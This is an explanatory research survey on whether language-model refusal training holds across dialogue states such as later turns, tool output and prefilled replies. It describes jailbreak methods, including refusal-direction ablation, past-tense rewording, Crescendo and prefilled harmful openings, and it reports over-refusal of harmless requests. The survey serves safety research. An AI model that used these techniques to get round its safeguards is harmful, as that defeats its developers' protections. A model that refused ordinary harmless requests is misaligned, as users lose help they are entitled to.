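# Does safety training generalise across dialogue states or only across surface content?

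## What does safety training teach, and what is a dialogue state?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to respect the authority of its instructions. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of refusing. Fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning then turn it into an assistant that answers most questions and refuses some.

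Developers cannot show a model every harmful request, so they rely on generalisation. They expect a model that has practised refusing many harmful questions to refuse ones it has never seen. The model will meet new topics, wordings and languages, but it can also meet the same request in different places. The request can be the opening message, the twentieth message, a line in a web page the model has just fetched, or a step in a half-finished job. A model could handle new topics well and still fail when an old topic appears in a new place. This matters because models now often work as agents, using tools over several steps, and an agent spends most of its time in situations that look little like a single question.

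### One conversation, one stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, adding control tokens, or role tags, that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", which the model then continues.

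For example, a visitor might ask a public library's chat assistant whether the library is open this Sunday. The stream starts with a system tag and the library's instruction to answer visitors' questions about opening hours and loans, followed by a user tag and the visitor's question. The software adds the tag that opens an assistant message and sends the stream to the model. The model doesn't have the hours, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function (an hours lookup) and an argument (Sunday's date). The library's program, not the model, reads the call and does the lookup. It then appends the result under a tool tag and sends the stream back to the model, which answers that the library is closed on Sunday. OpenAI's *function calling* guide divides this loop into five steps, from the request that lists the available tools to a final response or another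 tool call. A model that keeps repeating this loop is called an agent.

Without the tag that opens the assistant's message, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying, according to Hugging Face. A developer can also write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling.

Each model family has its own tags, so the same role becomes an entirely different token sequence from one family to the next, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two reasoning models with downloadable weights, lists five roles in order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Each message from the model also has a channel, which marks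 it as reasoning, a tool call or an answer that the user sees. Developers are supposed to delete the reasoning from earlier turns as the conversation grows, so the model's input at turn five does not include the full text of turns one to four.

The tags are meant to indicate how much authority a piece of text has, as well as who wrote it. A model should treat text under a user tag as a request to answer, and text under a tool tag as information to use, never as a command to obey. Developers train models to follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, because a tag is only another token in the input and the model has to learn what it means.

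### How models learn to refuse

The simplest method is demonstration. Developers collect prompts with ideal replies, and fine-tuning raises the probability of each token of the reply given everything before it. Usually the model is trained to predict only the assistant's text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, masks user turns and tool responses during this stage, for example. A model trained this way practises refusal only at the positions where its examples contain one, after the text that precedes it in those examples.

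Preference data adds comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two replies and a label for the better reply. When the prompt is harmful, the better reply is normally the refusal. Training then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other, either directly or through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the labels.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI has done this. Its reasoning models o1 and o3 learned by a method named deliberative alignment. A model receives a prompt with the written safety policy attached and produces reasoning and an answer; a judge model throws out the unsafe answers; the surviving examples keep the reasoning but drop the policy from the prompt, so that the trained model has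 to recall it. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct refusals. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer with $s = 0$ earns nothing however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays within policy can still score well.

Both graders in that scheme look at the prompt and the final response. Published recipes generally work the same way, with one prompt and one reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's safety stage used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The classic training example, then, is a single harmful question followed by a refusal. It is hard to tell how strongly such examples dominated, because training pipelines are "often undisclosed" (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026,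 *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*). They were not the only kind, since OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models to follow the instruction hierarchy and to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

### Surface content and dialogue state

Surface content is the topic, wording, language and format of a request. Dialogue state is where the model is in the interaction when it has to respond. This state has six components, and the classic training example fixes all six.

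| Component | In the classic example | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Turn position | First message | Tenth message |
| Role carrying the request | User | Tool output, system text, the model's own reasoning |
| Task phase | No task under way | Some steps of a job already done |
| Preceding context | Nothing, or a short system message | Long documents, earlier answers, worked examples |
| Output channel | Written text | Reasoning, tool call |
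| Place within the reply | Before the first token | Several sentences in |

Even if each component had only three values, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the classic example is just one of them. Some combinations make no sense, others rarely occur, and the components depend on each other (a tenth turn always has nine turns of context before it). Still, the number gives a rough sense of how small the covered region could be.

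Safety training also generalises imperfectly across content. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic composition. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the more suspicious-sounding one, even though the dialogue state was the same. A missed refusal therefore does not prove that safety training failed to generalise across states. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, researchers need matched designs, which hold the request fixed and change only the state.

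### Two hypotheses about the learned rule

A model's refusal policy can be written as a conditional probability, $P(\text{refuse} \mid c, s)$, where $c$ is the content of the request and $s$ the dialogue state. What did safety training do to this function? One possibility is that the model learned a rule about harm:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid c, s) \approx f(c) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The other possibility is that the model learned a rule specific to the dialogue states in its training data. Then $P(\text{refuse} \mid c, s) \approx f(c)$ holds only when $s$ resembles a training state. In other states, the probability falls back to a baseline $b(c)$, the rate at which the model would have refused without safety training.

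Single-question data cannot distinguish these two rules. If every example has the same dialogue state, both rules give the same output on every example, so their training loss is the same. Which rule the model learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn and on what it learned in pretraining, and developers choose neither directly.

The two rules predict different behaviour outside the training states. Suppose a model refuses a request 98 times in 100 when a user opens a conversation with it. If the model learned the rule about harm, it should refuse about as often at turn ten or in the middle of a coding job. If it learned the state-bound rule, its refusal rate should fall towards the baseline in those states, even though the request is word for word the same. The remedy also depends on which rule the model learned. Training on a wider range of harmful questions should improve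 refusal in every state if the rule is general. If the rule is state-bound, extra single-turn questions would do little for turn ten, while examples placed at turn ten would help, though mostly there. A retraining experiment is therefore better evidence of which rule the model learned than a drop in refusals, which can have other causes, such as a long context that makes the model worse at everything.

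Nothing forces a clean answer. A simple mixture is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid c, s) = w(s)\,f(c) + \bigl(1 - w(s)\bigr)\,b(c),$$

where $w(s)$, between 0 and 1, measures how far safety training reaches into state $s$. The rule about harm sets $w$ to 1 everywhere; the state-bound rule sets it to 1 in the training states and 0 outside them. Real models could have a different $w$ for each component, with refusals that survive a change of turn and fail in tool calls, say. The weight could vary with content too, if flagrant requests meet a refusal everywhere while borderline ones slip through.

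A good policy *should* depend on dialogue state in one case, when deciding whether to follow an instruction. "Send this file to the following address" may be fine from the user but is an attack when it comes from a web page. To resist such planted instructions, called prompt injections, a model has to distinguish between roles. The invariance at stake therefore concerns harm, so help that is too harmful to give a user at turn one should still be refused at turn ten. Injections raise a parallel question, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) frames as perception against memorisation. A model that perceives the text as tool output can ignore the command however it is phrased, while one that has memorised common attacks will ignore those but may obey an unfamiliar one.

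### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the network. At each token and each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They read the activations at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, averaged them within each group and subtracted:

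$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. The candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts is the model's refusal direction.

They removed the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$ (where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one), at every layer and every token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then mostly complied. When they instead added $r$ at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

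A single direction handled harmful requests of many kinds, which supports generality over content. This does not establish a general rule about harm, because the experiment varied the content but kept the dialogue state fixed: each request came in the first turn, in the user role, before any reply had begun. Later work has mostly kept that set-up. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts the direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless single-turn prompts, all with the same one-line system message, and Son and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Under both hypotheses, we would expect a common direction in the first turn. The hypotheses differ on whether a harmful request at turn ten, or in the middle of a task, shifts the activations in the same way.

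One result from the original experiments does bear on dialogue state. Arditi and colleagues built the removal permanently into the models' weights and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what it should have refused, on 159 harmful requests. The rate was 22.6% for Llama-2 7B with the default system message and 79.9% without it, while for Qwen 7B it was 79.2% with the message and 74.8% without. Changing only the preceding context therefore raised Llama's rate by about 57 points and lowered Qwen's by about 4. Llama's system message contains explicit safety guidelines, which probably explain part of its difference, but a follow-up analysis suggested that the message's wording did not account for all of it.

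*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced the refusal direction's origin in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content settles during pretraining, but post-training builds the refusal direction almost from scratch. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model is only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0.07 is roughly the upper end of chance. In all four models in the study, the decision to refuse can be read at a control token just before the reply, a fixed place in the template. One would expect both findings if refusal were a state-bound rule, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because a decision measured at that token could also exist elsewhere.

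The evidence partly supports a single refusal direction. Removing it from OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments essentially unchanged. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Models without the safety direction still refused 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Son and colleagues found more overlap, 0.70 to 0.79, between refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because the model does not know the answer. Adding the directions had a strong effect in their Llama model and a weaker one in Gemma.

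Reasoning models fit the account least well. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from four of them and got more harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and the removal typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and steered the model against its refusal direction. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when its original written reasoning was left in place, 70% when that reasoning was deleted, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. When the new reasoning was pasted into the unsteered model, it complied with 48%. This is one small model, which learned from another model's outputs and has no documented safety training of its own. But in this model,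 at least, refusal depends partly on text the model has already written, which is part of the dialogue state.

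## How can an effect of dialogue state be told from an effect of content?

A matched design can separate the two effects by varying content and dialogue state independently, so that each kind of request appears in each kind of state. The smallest version has four cells. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| | Trained state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained content | 95% | 60% |
| New content | 90% | 30% |

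### Reading the four cells

The main effect of a factor is the average change in refusal when only that factor changes. New content lowers refusal by 5 points in the trained state and 30 points in the new state, an average of 17.5. A new state lowers it by 35 points with trained content and 60 points with new content, an average of 47.5. State has the larger effect in this example.

If the two losses simply added up, the model would refuse new content in a new state 95 − 5 − 35 = 55% of the time. The actual figure is 30%. The gap is the interaction:

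$$I = (30 - 60) - (90 - 95) = -25 \text{ points}.$$

An evaluator who tested new topics only in the first turn, and trained topics only at turn ten, would find refusal rates of 90% and 60% and have no reason to expect the 30% rate for new topics at turn ten. Including that fourth cell also tightens the estimate of $w(s)$, the weight that measures how far safety training extends to state $s$. Suppose $w$ is the same for both kinds of content. Because the baseline refusal rate cannot be negative, the trained-content row limits $w$ to at most 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and the new-content row lowers that limit to 0.30/0.90, or one third.

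Percentages can mislead near 0 and 100. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) crossed two languages with four ways of placing a request in time, using 60 harmful requests for each combination. Both factors are surface content, but the same arithmetic applies to dialogue state. GPT-5.1 answered safely 61.7% of the time in English and the present tense, 16.7% in English and the past tense, 30.0% in Hausa (a West African language) and the present tense, and 15.0% in Hausa and the past tense. If the two effects simply added, the last figure would be 16.7 + 30.0 − 61.7 = −15%, which is impossible. The apparent interaction of +30 points arises largely because the safe-response rate had little room left to fall.

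Comparing odds rather than percentages avoids predicting impossible refusal rates. In the invented example, the odds of refusal in the first three cells are 19 to 1, 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the two losses multiply, the odds in the fourth cell should be 9 × 1.5 / 19 = 0.71, a refusal rate of 42%. The observed rate falls short of this prediction by 12 points instead of 25, so part of the interaction came from the choice of scale. With 60 independent requests per cell, the 95% margin of error on the −25-point interaction would be about ±19 points.

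It is harder to know which cell a test belongs to, because developers rarely publish their safety data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven open models on written refusals of 80 harmful requests, mixed with harmless conversations and no tool calls. They then tested whether the models would call a web-retrieval tool for 296 other harmful requests. This test belongs in the fourth cell, where the content and the output channel are both new. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 points in the three models that still used the tool normally for harmless requests, so refusal training can have an effect even in this cell. The harmful calls that remained could be due to either change, and separating the two would require results from the other cells as well.

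### How well does refusal travel across content?

The state-bound hypothesis usually comes with the optimistic assumption that a model which refuses in one state will refuse nearly anything harmful in that state. This is close to true for direct requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested frontier models with direct harmful requests in six categories of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied, and Gemini 3 Flash complied 3.3% of the time on average, ranging from 0 to 10% by category. The models' developers may have trained on all six categories, though, so these results are weak evidence that refusal transfers from one kind of content to another.

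Safety training generalises much less well to a change of tense. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did the thing in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one past-tense attempt at each, and 88% after up to 20 attempts. With 20 attempts, compliance rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. The future tense worked less well (61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude), so an unfamiliar verb form cannot be the whole explanation, and the models seem to have treated questions about the past as harmless.

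These models are old, but later tests found the same weakness. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, measured past-tense success rates of 28 to 51% in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Said and Sani tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Across both languages, the share of safe answers was 40% in the present tense, 16% in the past and 57% in the future, and the direction of the effect was the same in all three models. Their requests covered exam cheating and tax evasion as well as weapons, which may explain the low present-tense figure and makes the levels hard to compare with those of 2024.

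A reasonable objection to all of these results is that asking how students cheated five years ago is not quite the same request as asking how to cheat tomorrow, and a model with a sensible policy might answer more of the past-tense questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that OpenAI's o1 models often gave past-tense answers that would be less useful to an attacker. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but it hardly explains a jump from 1% to 57% under a judge that checks whether the answer completes the original harmful task.

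Their retraining experiment is more informative than the attack. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. Once its training included the past tense, the model could refuse past-tense requests on new topics. But it also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. Park and colleagues found a larger increase in unnecessary refusals in Llama-3.1 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning cut past-tense success from 42% to 3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that sounded alarming rose from 29% to 80%.

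Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected refusal to transfer across languages, in contrast to tenses, because models represent different languages in similar ways. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and an unsafe answer. They took versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, trained them on English pairs only, and tested them on 1,400 new prompts in each of the 12 languages. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

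That is impressive transfer on average, but some languages did much worse. The larger model gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of the English prompts, 13.5% of the Slovak ones and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. Training on all 12 languages brought Slovenian down to 1.5%, but it used twelve times as many examples, so the number of languages and the amount of data changed together. Runs that trained the smaller model on one language each give a fairer comparison. English training left 0.9% of answers unsafe in English and 6.2% in Latvian. Latvian training left 8.1% unsafe in Latvian and 35% in English. Refusal clearly transfers better from some training languages than from others. Some multilingual refusal may also have survived the removal, and the English examples may have revived it instead of building it anew.

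Results also vary by model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training in high-resource languages alone, Gemma-2 9B had a 1.2% attack success rate on one multilingual test, while Qwen3-8B had 5.9% on that test and 23.4% on another. Among the late-2025 models, GPT-5.1 was 15 points less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 was 7 points safer in Hausa.

A model that refuses more requests of every kind can appear to have transferred its safety training to new kinds of harm, so its refusals of harmless requests need checking too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse only requests for political persuasion and manipulation. Unsafe answers on three broad tests of harm fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse. Mixing harmless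 requests into the training data reversed much of this increase. In one such run, using the model's own checked answers to those requests instead of answers from elsewhere cut refusals of safe prompts from 15.2% to 5.2%, with only a modest rise in unsafe answers. Some of the transfer across harms is probably real, but the drop from 26.3% to 0.1% doesn't show how much.

Content transfer is therefore incomplete even when the dialogue state never changes. A rule that covered all harmful content in the trained state would not lose more than 50 points to a change of tense. In experiments on state, a 30-point drop at turn ten is little evidence of a state effect if the request also has a new wording that would have caused the same drop in the first turn.

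### What else can look like an effect of state?

Wording often changes along with the state. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack from 2024, starts on innocent topics and moves gradually towards a harmful one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that its final question is sometimes in the past tense, and that a past-tense question alone is often enough. Sending an identical final message with and without the earlier conversation separates the two effects. *Automating Deception* (2025) made this kind of comparison and found that history raised the average success rate by 12.1 points in GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.55 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The message has to make sense by itself, because if it uses "it" or "that method" to refer to something earlier, deleting the history also removes part of the request.

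A harmful aim can also be spread over several messages, none of which shows it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that every Crescendo turn can look harmless in isolation, which makes the attack hard for single-turn defences to detect. A model that fails here may have a good rule about harm but not have inferred the aim from the separate messages. To test this, researchers can merge the messages into one opening message and check whether the model refuses it. They can also place a single openly harmful request after a series of unrelated harmless turns, so that only its position is new.

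A different control, a harmless task in the same state, tests whether the model has lost general ability, as it may in a long context. Nawal and colleagues gave their models the same web address with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. The models called the tool for 95 to 100% of the summaries and 8 to 90% of the harmful requests, so an inability to use the tool does not explain why they called it less often for harmful requests. The equivalent for long conversations is to ask easy, harmless questions at the same depth, after filler of the same length. Ability also affects scoring, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that incoherent answers make safety judgments unreliable.

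Longer conversations usually give the attacker more attempts, which is a rival explanation for many multi-turn failures. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show how a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. In their main test, with one reply per request, their stricter judge had found no successes. With 100 replies, it found at least one for half of the requests, and neither the content nor the state had changed. (Some of the replies were incoherent, and picking the worst of 100 also gives a judge 100 chances to be wrong.)

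The number of attempts can also be unequal in the other direction. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small test with five conversations per model, the attacking model refused to write three of its attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini may have looked more robust than it was. A fair design either gives every state the same number of attempts, fixed in advance, or scores each reply separately. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

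Automated judges often fail the second half of that condition. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages as an attack on three open models. The success rate was 96.0% under a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a language model with a written rubric. They read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Even reasonable judges differ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 88% success rate for past-tense requests to GPT-4o falls to 65% or 73% under the two other judges they tried.

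Judge errors do most damage when they vary with the state. If a judge catches a share $t$ of truly unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share $e$ of safe ones, the measured success rate is

$$a = t\,p + e\,(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the true rate. Take invented values of $p = 5\%$ and $t = 90\%$ in two states. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies in the first turn but 20% in tool calls, where refusals look different, the measured rates are about 6% and 24%. The model behaved identically in both states, and the whole difference came from the judge. Using the same judge everywhere does not fix this. Researchers need people to label a sample of replies from *every* cell, without knowing which cell each reply came from, and then to estimate $t$ and $e$ separately for each. Said and Sani checked 270 replies against human experts and found 86.7% agreement overall, but an overall figure can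 conceal exactly this kind of uneven error. Their judge, a Gemini model, also rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe in a sample where GPT-4o rated 18% safe.

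## Is refusal tied to the opening words of a reply?

In the chat models that researchers have tested with prefilled openings, refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, although training on other positions in the reply can weaken this dependence. Changing the position within the reply is the smallest change a researcher can make to the dialogue state, because the request, turn and role stay the same and only the words already in the reply differ. These matched comparisons are easy to build because a developer can prefill any opening.

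### What safety training changes, token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named the problem shallow safety alignment. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two versions of a model then scored the same answers token by token: the base model, fresh from pretraining, and the aligned model, which had also had safety training. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

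$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. If only two tokens were possible, $D_k$ would be zero when the models gave them the same probabilities, and 2.65 if safety training had raised one token's probability from 5% to 95%.

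In Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the aligned model's next-token predictions diverged sharply from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were much closer to them after that. Safety training had mainly changed how replies begin. The aligned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

Changing the opening of a reply was enough to shift the behaviour of both the base and aligned versions. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply started with a short refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, without any safety training. Gemma's base model went from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The aligned Llama almost never complied by default, but it did so 42.1% of the time when its reply started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when it started with the first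 40.

Fine-tuning gives further evidence that refusal depends on a reply's opening words. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the aligned Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes. With this penalty, full fine-tuning on the harmful examples produced a rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%, so protecting five positions preserved nearly all of the refusal behaviour. These are small, old models, though, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence does not establish that post-training affects only style.

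### Why the change stops so early

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

The probability of a harmful reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so training can bring it close to zero by lowering only the first. Nothing in the usual data trains the model to lower the later ones too. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the grader has almost none to penalise.

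Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens of a refusal leave little to learn, because even the base model can predict much of what follows "I cannot". When a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient that raises that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it falls from 0.95 at $p = 5\%$ to 0.01 at $p = 99\%$. They prove that later positions stay close to the base model if the probabilities of the correct tokens are near 1. But the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were nearer 0.5, where the gradient is still half its maximum, so the theorem explains why the signal is weaker at later positions but not why it would be absent. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the weak signal to the longer context behind later tokens,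 which dilutes their gradients. The missing-data explanation is easier to test, since one can add the data and measure the effect.

### Replies that start badly and recover

Qi and colleagues did so with recovery examples, in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 256 harmful requests. The refusal came at the start half the time and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of harmful answer. Ordinary instructions in the training mix preserved the model's general behaviour.

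When the reply began with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Protection against other attacks improved less evenly. Adding an optimised string of characters after the request still worked 18.4% of the time on the same instructions, down from 36.5%.

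Extra refusal training of any kind might have produced some of this gain. To check, Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of the same Llama model on the same safety data, changing only where the refusal was placed. They tested each version with a compliant opening and with a harmful passage partway through a refusal. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training on | Success after a compliant opening | Success after a harmful passage inside a refusal |
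|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a bad opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from points throughout the reply | 7–21% | 3–6% |

We would expect this pattern if the refusal rule were tied to dialogue state. Training on more refusals in the usual place left the model highly vulnerable, while training on refusals in new places helped, especially in the places the examples covered. But the rule isn't confined to the exact training positions. Training the model to recover from a bad opening also removed more than half of the failures in the middle of a refusal, a state that training had never covered.

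Recovery training protects a model less as the harmful opening gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, began Gemma-2 9B's replies with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The ordinary model then refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47 to 61% of the time. That is a big improvement, but the model is still far from refusing consistently at every point in a reply. The improvement was also fragile. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate following 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

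### Harm is still readable at the assistant header

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the harm, or it may represent the harm without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this, with no additional training, by inserting a second assistant header (the control tokens that open the model's message) in the middle of a reply. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished reply, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original continues.

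In Gemma-2 9B, adding the header after 500 harmful tokens raised the refusal rate from about zero to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the header, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500. Both results are consistent with refusal being tied to the start of a message, where the models learned to refuse, because a new header returns them to that position. The models can recognise the harm, but they don't act on it when they continue a reply without a new header.

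A second version of the method skips the extra text and instead uses a linear classifier on the model's activations at the inserted header to predict whether the conversation is harmful. Its accuracy was above 99.5% across several model families, much higher than that of the same kind of classifier applied at the last generated word. On Gemma, it flagged at least 99.7% of the 500-token cases and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

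The classifier is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than these figures suggest, because after 500 tokens the harm is already in the text. A separate IBM classifier that read only the conversation caught 96 to 100% of the same cases. The result from a DeepSeek model is more informative. There, the header often failed to bring back a refusal but the classifier still flagged nearly everything, which suggests that recognising harm did not reliably lead the model to refuse.

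*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) seems to contradict this. A harm classifier trained at the start of the reply did only slightly better than chance after a compliant opening. But that classifier was applied to ordinary tokens and relied on the signal having the same form as at the start. The two results could both be true if the information about harm survives, but in a different place or form from the one the refusal rule depends on.

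### Moving the refusal sentence

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety examples paired a refusal sentence with an explanation of why the request was harmful. Between versions of the training data, Kim and Kim changed only the position of the refusal sentence, except in one version that left it out. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B, with two test sets in each column.

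| Place of the refusal sentence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Middle | 3%, 3% | 58%, 52% |
| End | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| None, explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

The model could refuse without a stock refusal phrase at the start of its reply. Adding the phrase made it turn away many more harmless requests. Even a neutral opening had this effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the share of harmless requests the model answered on the first test set fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening seems to encourage the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request.

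A refusal sentence at the end of a reply doesn't show that the decision to refuse comes at the end, because an answer that starts by explaining why something is illegal has already declined to help in its first few words. Kim and Kim varied the requests in their tests but not the start of the reply, so it remains unclear whether a late refusal sentence helps a model recover from a compliant opening.

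### Putting a decision before the answer

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that refusal depends mostly on the first tokens the model writes, and they try to improve those tokens. Before each reply, their model writes a short assessment of the user's intent and then a decision to comply or refuse. In the simpler of two training schemes, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision on the last turn is to refuse in a known attack or to comply in a known harmless chat.

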